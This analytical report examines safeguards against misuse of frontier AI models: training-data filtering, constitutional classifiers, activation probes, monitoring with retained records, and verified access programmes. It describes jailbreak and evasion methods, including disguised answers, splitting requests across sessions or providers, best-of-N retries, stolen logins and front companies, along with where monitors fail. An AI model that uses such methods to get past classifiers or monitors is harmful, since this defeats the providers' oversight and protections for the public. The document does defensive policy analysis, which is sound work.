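A module can isolate a subject only if the rest of the training data does not teach the same ability. A programmer looking for a memory error to repair needs much of the same skill as an intruder trying to exploit it. A model might therefore learn from ordinary code and bug reports how to attack software, even if it never sees a security paper. The Frontier Model Forum warns that dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering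 can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defensive work.

GRAM's results do not settle this. Its cybersecurity data consisted of academic papers, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted such papers without asking it to find a flaw or write an exploit. A model could get worse at predicting security papers and still be good at breaking into computers. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

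Biology looks more promising, since some dangerous work depends on specialised facts that most users never need. But the Frontier Model Forum says that removing all dual-use knowledge would severely damage a model's usefulness for science and medicine. GRAM's developers propose restoring it for the vaccine developers and security teams who need it, but the difficulty is then deciding who qualifies. Once a module is on, this approach offers no protection against a dishonest employee or a stolen login.

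### What laboratories use now

Data filtering is already common in released models. Maiwald and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, along with two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out many viral sequences. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of its open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues complain that developers have not said precisely what they removed or how they judged the results, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the filters add.

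Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will. It experimented with selectively reducing cybersecurity skills while training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as weaker at cybersecurity than Claude Mythos Preview, but the model was also less capable overall, so it is unclear how much the experiment contributed. The company still released it with cyber safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers generally rely more on measures applied after training, which are easier to implement and assess.

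A convincing test would put a GRAM model of commercial size through the usual post-training, then compare its performance with its modules on and off. Nobody yet knows whether instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, would preserve the separation. Testers would give the model web access and supplied documents, ask it to write working exploits and plan difficult biology work, and check that its ordinary programming and science had not got worse. They would also need to retrain it on hundreds of millions of tokens. If its exploit writing fell to the level of older public models but its programming did not decline, providers could safely narrow the classifiers that now block many legitimate requests. If its programming declined too, removal might still suit parts of biology, but it would be a poor way to control hacking.

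## The case for filtering and monitoring around the model

A developer that cannot remove a model's hacking skills without damaging its programming ability can still check the model's inputs and outputs. It can retrain a small classifier for this in weeks without changing the main model, and it can test the classifier separately. The serving layer can also compare an account's requests today with those from last week, which a model working on a single conversation cannot do. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's models, argues that current methods of training models to reject harmful requests are not robust enough.

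### Training a classifier from a written list

The quickest way to make a classifier is to prompt an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such a classifier is easy to set up and adjust, but every check adds delay and uses computing power, and a smaller model may be less accurate. Training a dedicated classifier takes longer, but each check then uses less computing power.

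*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers. Staff write a constitution, here a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list forbids content about acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of school chemistry. A helpful-only model then writes questions and answers for the items on both sides. To add variety, the developers translate and rephrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They also include harmless requests written by contractors. Without the allowed items, the classifier tends to flag the whole subject. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the list and generate new examples.

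The 2025 system used this data to train an input classifier and an output classifier. After every token of an answer, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. In training, the developers compared the estimate at each token with a single label for the whole answer, so the classifier learned to flag harmful answers before the dangerous part appeared.

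### What attackers found in 2025

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that got answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted only if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of them succeeded on all ten questions. Anthropic traced one apparent success to a software error that had let the service send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

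The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be a usable product. Anthropic built a version that needed less computing power and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Of these, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% when the model had no classifiers. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic, and running the model with it took 23.7% more computing power.

The company then ran a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system held for five days. Over the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By then, 339 people who had passed at least one question had spent about 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic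 grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company left its classifiers unchanged all week. Both points are fair, but a criminal group would have more than a week.

### Checking the question and answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced a weakness in the 2025 design to its use of separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. The output classifier examined the answer without the question, so some attackers got the model to word its answer in a way that made sense only alongside the question. Others scattered a request through harmless material, so the input classifier never received it in a recognisable form.

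These disguises also make the model less capable, so an attacker who gets past the filter this way has a worse assistant. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with another. But the difference between the two scores worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

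Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the model's answer together with the question, while the model is still writing. It was harder to fool than the pair but took 50% more compute to run.

A cascade reduces the compute needed for monitoring by having one classifier check every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a better classifier that uses more compute. In one such system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. A false alarm from the first classifier only triggers a closer look, so developers can make it very sensitive. They have to, because an attack it misses never reaches the second classifier.

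A probe makes the first check almost free. While a model processes text, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind calculates

harm score = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations at the current token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

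Single tokens can produce outlier scores, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. They also gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Without this weighting, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings because some of them led to harmful answers.

In the final system, a probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. This worked better than using either score alone because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

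| System | Computing cost, relative to the 2025 design | Red-team attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

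In these tests, a high-risk jailbreak was one that got useful detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions. The saving in computing is beyond doubt, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports only about 1% extra computing for Claude Opus 4. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table suggests. If the final system were no better than the 2025 design, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, red-teamers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. Anthropic also advertises an 87% fall in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% rate from 2025, and the fall from the table's 0.073% is about 30%.

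Roughly 1,700 hours of red-teaming against the final system produced no universal jailbreak. Paid participants did not find one for the cascade of two classifiers either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a failure to find a universal jailbreak does not prove that none exists.

### Probes for hacking

Those tests all used questions about weapons. Hacking is harder to filter because an agent may work for hours, and most of what it does looks like ordinary system administration. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. The probe updates a running summary of the session at every token, so earlier messages affect later scores. To train it to locate the harm within a session, the team split about 52,000 conversations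 into more than a million passages and had an AI judge label each one as harmful or harmless.

The team set the probe to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. On new sessions, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that judged the text. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labels made the same way as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt describing the policy. On single requests outside a long session, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and Kimi K3 caught 75.5%, but the probe flagged nearly twice as many harmless requests as Kimi K3 did.

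The probe reduced the model's output by 0.6% when it ran on an extra graphics processor, and by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors while 64 people were using the service.

A provider running a probe in a live service must plan for technical faults that accuracy figures don't measure. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running such probes, distinguishes inline probes, which can stop an answer, from asynchronous ones, which only observe. When an inline probe doesn't respond in time, the provider must decide whether to fail open, which lets the answer through unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks it. Failing closed is safer against weapons requests, but it turns a fault in the probe into an outage for customers.

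### After a flag

The mildest response to a flagged request is to fall back to a weaker model. A false alarm then gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none. This protects people only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability.

Rate limits make it harder for an attacker to succeed by trying repeatedly. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has an independent 1% chance of getting through. An attacker who can try 300 versions has a 95% chance of at least one success, while one who has to stop after 20 has an 18% chance. A limit on all requests would hurt businesses whose agents send thousands a day, so limiting only flagged requests makes more sense. More severe responses include ending the session, sending the exchange to a human reviewer, banning the account and, in the worst cases, contacting the police.

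How far a provider can go depends on how many of its alarms are real. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and flags 0.5% of the rest, close to the 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions that Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged. The classifier raises 99 true alarms. It also flags 0.5% of 9,999,900 harmless requests, which is about 50,000 false alarms. The chance that a flagged request is harmful is

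99 / (99 + 50,000) ≈ 0.2%

or about 1 in 500. The classifier is very accurate, but harmful requests are so rare that its few mistakes on harmless ones swamp the real finds.

This false-alarm rate is tolerable for automatic fallback, since 199 out of 200 harmless requests go through untouched, but it makes human review nearly unworkable. At five minutes per alarm, review takes about 4,200 hours. If the 10 million requests are one day's traffic, the company needs more than 500 full-time reviewers to find 99 harmful requests, and a reviewer who clears 500 false alarms between real cases may well miss the next one.

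Reducing the false alarms would change this considerably, while catching the hundredth harmful request would have little effect. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% would produce 5,000 false alarms, and about 1 flag in 50 would be real. A second check that dismissed 99% of the original false alarms and kept 99% of the real flags would leave about 600 cases, or 50 hours of reading, provided it did not repeat the first check's mistakes.

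Providers can also count flags by account, which separates attackers from the general public quite well but from professionals badly. If false alarms fell at random, someone who sends 100 harmless requests a month would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of getting five or more flags. In practice, false alarms fall repeatedly on virologists and penetration testers, whose normal work resembles an attack, so an automatic ban after a fixed number of flags would be a mistake.

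### Where Fable 5's filters draw the line

After restoring Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a finer division of cybersecurity requests than the three groups it had described before.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
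| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already can | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, repairing known flaws, analysing logs, studying captured malware | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders. Defenders use some of them, such as techniques for evading antivirus software, but the company blocks these anyway because they are common in real attacks. In a separate category, high-risk dual use, Anthropic says the legitimate and harmful cases differ only in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Its classifiers cannot check either, so they are meant to block hired testers as well as criminals.

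The rule on finding flaws depends on what competing models can do. If they can find a particular flaw too, Anthropic wants Fable to find it and help repair it, because defenders gain more from that than attackers do. The rule makes sense as policy but is hard for a classifier to apply, because the classifier would have to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. The set of flaws the rule covers also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

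A provider can handle that uncertainty by leaving a wide safety margin. The classifier scores each request, and the provider chooses the threshold for blocking. Lowering the threshold widens the margin, which catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. With a wide margin, a small mistake by the classifier usually lets through something harmless. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the early bypasses as a plain failure of the restriction. Anthropic replied, in effect, that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had reached only the margin or other borderline requests.

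### A filter weaker than the model

The disguised answers that got past the 2025 design support Wybitul's objection that attackers can exploit a classifier that is less capable than the model it guards.

A classifier can recognise a weapon design without being able to produce one, and judging is usually easier than doing. Probes further narrow the gap between the classifier and the model because they use the model's own processing. If the model has worked out what a disguised request means, its activations should contain some trace of that. Anthropic argues that activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output.

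Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on successful jailbreaks of Beam, recorded by an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The attacker had succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts without the probe, but only 0.56% would have succeeded and stayed unflagged to the end of the answer with the probe running. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. The attacker also had no feedback from the probe. Someone who could see which attempts it stopped could adapt, so the rate would probably be higher than 0.56% in public use.

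The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version of a model, and that probes may generalise poorly to the more complex cases found in real use. In Anthropic's tests, a probe used alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than a separate classifier did. For now, the best evidence favours using a probe and a classifier together.

### Harm spread over many requests

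Decomposition works against classifiers as well as refusals, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers can also spread the steps across accounts. A better classifier would not help much if it still judged one exchange at a time, because each step may be harmless by itself.

A probe that carries information forward can help within a single session. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on sessions of up to 221,000 tokens. Its detection got worse as the earlier conversation grew longer, but remained better than the other methods they compared.

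A provider needs records to detect misuse that spans several sessions, which is why Anthropic applied its 30-day retention rule even to businesses whose contracts had promised no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt and waits for one to work. The attack is easy to recognise when the variations are seen together, though any one of them may look like just an odd request. Espionage and extortion campaigns also tend to be detectable only across many requests.

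Stored records also help with the base-rate problem. An analyst who can see an account's other activity, and not just the flagged request, can dismiss many of the 50,000 false alarms without reading each one closely.

Monitoring of this kind works best against attackers who are in a hurry. A patient attacker can spread the work over more than 30 days, or use several companies' models so that no provider has a record of the whole pattern. Testers at Trajectory Labs divided the work this way when they completed exploits with help from a second model. Sharing threat reports between companies would help somewhat, but each company would still search only its own records.

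### Records the provider cannot read

Many banks, hospitals and law firms buy AI services only with zero data retention, meaning the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safeguards for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. An attacker who gains access to such an account therefore escapes the checks that work across sessions.

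Anthropic's retention rule closed this gap but deterred some users. Its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 despite these safeguards. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to test the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

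Both companies have since proposed ways to keep monitoring traffic without having their staff read it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes keeping the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen logins and of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, then send any flags to the customer. If customers choose fully automated review, which is also available when they use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, nobody at Anthropic needs to read the flagged text. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also scans records that its staff cannot read, but it sends OpenAI the category and severity of each alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it needs some context over time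 to detect risks, so the companies differ less on the need for monitoring than on who should hold the data and act on the results.

If a thief has stolen a bank's login, the bank's own security team is probably the best group to investigate, so it makes sense to send the flag there. But if the customer is a front company, the same flag goes to the attacker. OpenAI receives the alert, so it could act against the front company, but it would have only a label to go on. When only 1 alarm in 500 is real, a label is weak grounds for cutting off a hospital. OpenAI lets customers appeal by sharing the relevant records, which helps innocent customers but requires them to give up some of the privacy they paid for.

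*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* also argues that software has to unlock data to scan it, so "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it". When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Anthropic also decided to let eligible customers use Fable with no retention until its new scheme was ready, which brought back the original blind spot for those customers. OpenAI could close that blind spot for particular models, because it reserves the right in its developer documentation to exclude them from zero retention.

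### The burden on legitimate users

Cunningham and colleagues' system refused 0.05% of production traffic, while Fable 5 at its launch, using classifiers from the same company, sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. The results differ mainly because the older system's forbidden list covered a narrow set of weapons topics and Fable's covered nearly all of biology. A low false-positive rate for one list therefore does not predict the rate for another.

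Critics thought Fable's restrictions went too far. One critic quoted in Fortune (2026) at the launch argued that concentrating such capabilities in few hands slows scientific progress. Anthropic defended the restrictions by saying that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for people with no interest in biology.

The August 2026 update gives that defence some support. Staff rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. This led to the 85% fall in biology fallbacks two months after the launch. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no miss rate. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of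 the fall came from better accuracy rather than greater leniency.

The update did little for professional biologists, whose dual-use requests to Fable still went to Claude Opus 5. Retraining cannot enable a classifier to identify who is asking, so Anthropic plans to offer these users trusted access.

### Retraining after a discovery

The best argument for the serving layer is that it can be repaired quickly. A June 2026 report by Amazon researchers led to Fable 5's withdrawal. Anthropic then trained a new classifier in about two weeks, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Changing the main model that quickly would have been harder and might have altered its behaviour elsewhere.

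The repair also made the classifier flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, the opposite of what happened in biology. The two cases suggest that in an emergency, a provider can block a broad area around the attack within days or weeks, but needs longer to work out which harmless requests it can safely release. In the meantime, users have some harmless requests blocked.

A provider can fix only the weaknesses it knows about. Anthropic pays outsiders to find them through bug bounties, runs a HackerOne programme where researchers can report cyber jailbreaks, and works with government testers in the United States and Britain, who it says have materially improved its systems' security. An attacker who finds a jailbreak and doesn't report it can keep using it until the provider detects it in its records. Fast retraining and retained records therefore depend on each other,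 and both are less effective when the provider keeps no records of a customer's use.

Everything in the serving layer also depends on the company that runs the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of governing AI models in use and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. That readiness holds only where the provider cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. The paper rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Even probes, which use the model's own activations, are separate programs that a thief with the weights can leave out.

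## The case for verifying who the user is

Since a classifier cannot identify the user, Wybitul proposes getting that information from outside the conversation, through identity documents, employers and professional certificates. These are much harder to fake than a claim in a prompt.

### Wybitul's proposal

The provider works with experts to sort sensitive subjects into categories by field and level of risk, and chooses a credential for each category. As the model writes an answer, a classifier checks whether the content falls into one of these categories. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the required credential. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, anyone can get basic knowledge, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. A vaccine developer who wants to know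 which surface features antibodies recognise gets an answer after proving once that they hold the certificate. A user without it gets a message explaining which credential they would need.

Decomposition works because providers usually answer questions that look harmless by themselves. Wybitul's system would instead refuse such questions in the restricted categories until the user had passed the check, so an attacker would need a real certificate rather than better wording.

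User verification needs finer categories than those in existing safety rules, which mostly classify whole organisms or compounds. Work with a dangerous pathogen involves obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and running specialised equipment, and experts would rate each of these steps by how often it serves harmless and harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention already does something similar by listing the precursors of weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Wybitul concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of knowledge that harmless work also needs. In those cases a provider must either require verification for ordinary biology or leave that knowledge available to people who would misuse it.

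Verification also needs a way to recognise when a restricted subject comes up. An output classifier could do this, with the usual weaknesses of classifiers. Wybitul's more ambitious idea is to store each restricted subject in its own module inside the model and check the user's credentials whenever that module becomes active. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would lose access to the knowledge stored in it. GRAM has since shown that modules can hold a subject fairly well, but in GRAM the provider switches them on in advance, whereas Wybitul's modules would have to activate themselves at the right moment.

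### What a check does to the odds

Wybitul argues that verification is a strict improvement for requests that providers already refuse. A legitimate user can accept the refusal, as now, or prove who they are and get the answer. Safety need not suffer if the checks deter the overwhelming majority of attackers. That condition matters a lot, because an attacker could use a stolen login to get answers that a flat refusal would withhold from everyone.

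Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand people who send a request means harm, and that an identity check stops 99% of them along with 10% of legitimate users. Among those who pass, about 1 in 90,000 means harm. Blocking the answer would then make sense only if one attacker did at least 90,000 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal, compared with 999 times before the check. However, the attackers who pass are those who could obtain a certificate or steal an account, and they can probably do more damage with the answer than those who failed.

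Requiring verification for requests that providers now answer would inconvenience users even if it worked perfectly. Wybitul estimated how many requests this would affect, using a million anonymised conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans that Anthropic had grouped by topic. Topics whose names contained terms such as "virus", "microb" and "protei" made up 0.85% of requests. Even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would therefore affect fewer than one request in a hundred. A similar count for all of biology gave 2.98%.

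The keyword search was rough and probably counted some topics that have little to do with pathogens, because it included "neuro" and words beginning with "cell". The data also left out businesses that use the API, where a single biotechnology company might send thousands of requests a day. The bigger problem is that an average doesn't show how unevenly the check would affect users, since a virologist would face it in almost everything they do with the model. For a virologist who can pass, this is a minor nuisance, and Wybitul puts the price of a commercial identity check at under $2 per user. But a virologist whose country does not issue the right certificate would lose most of the model's value.

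### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 chosen organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the aim was to give defenders time to repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals. In June the company added about 150 organisations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), these included power, water and healthcare companies.

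Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that by then the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. This is good evidence that verified access can put a dangerous ability to defensive use, but weaker evidence that the public became safer. In October, Anthropic (2026) admitted that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

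The Cyber Verification Program ran alongside Glasswing and blocked fewer requests from vetted security staff on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that the programme would have three tiers and include Mythos. Glasswing members move into the highest tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
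|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that suspected flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
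| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified penetration tester is subject to the same biology filters as everyone else. Anthropic also warns members that its classifiers may still block some of the work their tier allows.

### What applicants have to show

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm also needs one proof of its standing, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without that proof can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its services publicly, employs two certified testers and can document recent client work. Companies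 that test their own systems must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance.

Accreditation is stronger proof than a CVE credit because it requires an outside body to examine the firm. A CVE credit shows that the firm found a real flaw, but AI is making flaws much easier to find, and the credit was never evidence of good intentions.

Other requirements protect the account after approval. Programs usually log in to an AI service with an API key, which works like a password, so anyone who copies the key can use the account. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days. After that date, members can't use API keys and must use multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. On Anthropic's developer console, the two higher tiers already require members to turn API keys off. The replacement is Workload Identity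 Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own login system. The program then receives credentials that Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes as short-lived and limited in scope.

Red Team Access adds background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection. Applicants attest to these controls themselves, so Anthropic depends partly on their honesty and competence.

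The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show they have authority to test systems of this kind and list the work Red Team Access doesn't let them do. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, because most operators need only defensive help. Anthropic's guidance doesn't explain what the government checks or whether it can veto an applicant.

### Serving other people's customers

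By default, members can use the programme only for work on their own systems. A security firm can apply to run a managed service, in which its staff operate the model and the client receives only a finished, reviewed product such as a report. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet allow products that let customers write their own prompts.

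The reasoning is that a model is most dangerous when a malicious user can steer it. A user who can get only a patch or a security alert has much less to misuse. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, works this way. Mythos examines a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer cannot ask it to write an exploit. This seems a sensible compromise, although a list of flaws in widely used open-source code could help an attacker.

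### Biology and OpenAI's programmes

Verified access came later in biology. When Anthropic announced new support for scientists in August 2026, it was still working with the US government on a programme for life scientists and had just enrolled the first participants. By November, other researchers could apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

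OpenAI's life-sciences scheme requires a verifiable identity and institutional affiliation. It goes slightly beyond identity by also asking for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, so a cancer institute that wanted help growing a respiratory virus would at least have to explain why. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an earlier version for selected institutions with service agreements, in which OpenAI also considered their biosafety and security controls.

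In cybersecurity, OpenAI aimed for a wider group from the start. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle behind OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which is that advanced abilities should reach many defenders, but the level of access should depend on trust, validation and safeguards. The first participants ranged from open-source security teams to large companies. In April this contrasted clearly with Glasswing's closed group, but Anthropic's October tiers have made the two approaches much more alike. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much evidence each level of access should require.

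### Stolen and shared accounts

Verifying a tester's identity does not reveal when a thief is using the tester's login, because everything the provider checked is still true of the tester. Anthropic reports that some of the attempted misuse it saw in 2026 involved stolen or misappropriated logins from business customers. It found these cases difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

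Monitoring is harder on a verified account because exploit development is normal there. A sudden change in working hours or targets may be a better sign that the account has been stolen than the content of any request. Someone who steals a Red Team login also faces weaker filters than an ordinary user would, which makes these logins more attractive to steal.

Expiring credentials limit the damage from theft. If a key lasts seven days and a thief copies it at a random moment, it will work for another three and a half days on average. That is much better than a key that works for years, but still plenty of time to write an exploit. Shorter-lived credentials help more, unless the thief controls a computer inside the company and can keep requesting new ones.

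Colleagues can also share access without any theft. Anthropic's seat limits discourage this in the higher tiers, where every workspace loses access if an organisation exceeds its limit. On Team plans, which allow only Defense Access, approval covers every user in the organisation, so someone in accounting gets the same reduced safeguards as the security staff.

### Front organisations and resale

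A criminal can register a company, and a state can give one real employees and clients. The rule that a small testing firm must be at least a year old will stop people in a hurry, but a government can easily wait a year. The hardest case is a genuine security firm that does honest work for most clients and secretly serves an intelligence agency, because all its documents are authentic.

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a case from September 2026 in which people disguised themselves on a smaller scale. A researcher in an unsupported region reached Claude through servers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Anthropic also found requests arriving through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. The users had obscured the purpose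 of their work. A passport check would probably have stopped the automatically generated account. It would have been less effective against the platform, where many people whom Anthropic had never checked used one customer's account.

The limits on serving customers exist because of this kind of resale. They let Anthropic remove a member who passes on access without approval, but Anthropic first has to notice the resale. One clue is an account whose requests look like the work of dozens of unrelated laboratories, and spotting that pattern requires monitoring the account over time.

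### Insiders

The best-documented failure of restricted access happened on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Citing documents and one unnamed source, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) added that one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group guessed the model's location using leaked information about the company's practices. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared about two weeks later.

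Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. That is some reassurance against a wider break-in, but the group already had access to the model. Better checks on Glasswing's members would not have stopped these users, because they never applied. A verification programme has to cover everyone who can reach the model, including the provider's suppliers.

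Background checks and small teams reduce the risk from dishonest employees of approved customers, but they can't predict who will later take a bribe. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to biological AI tools, borrows from banking, where staff verify the identity of anyone opening an account and then watch for suspicious patterns. It argues that both steps are needed because an identity check alone misses gradual misuse and monitoring alone cannot show who was responsible. The proposal relies on universities and institutes to vet their scientists, since they already do so through hiring, training and ethics review. This saves effort, but it exposes the AI provider to the mistakes of institutions that vet badly.

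### When a state demands access

A government could order a verified company to hand over its access or run requests on the government's behalf. Phishing-resistant logins would not prevent this, because an authorised employee would be logging in, and secrecy laws might stop the company from warning the provider. There appears to be no publicly documented case of this.

When an organisation applies for access, Anthropic considers its legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel access or divert the capabilities. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Rejecting companies because of the laws that apply to them is probably the only precaution that works before anyone orders them to give access, but it treats an honest firm as a risk because of laws it cannot change.

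### Privacy and exclusion

Verification ties a real name to sensitive requests, and Anthropic keeps programme members' records by default. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for models without their usual filters. The records could be valuable to a thief, since a security team's conversations may describe unrepaired flaws. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools that analyse use without exposing individual conversations. Anthropic plans to address the risk by letting customers store the records themselves, which should help large companies more than freelancers.

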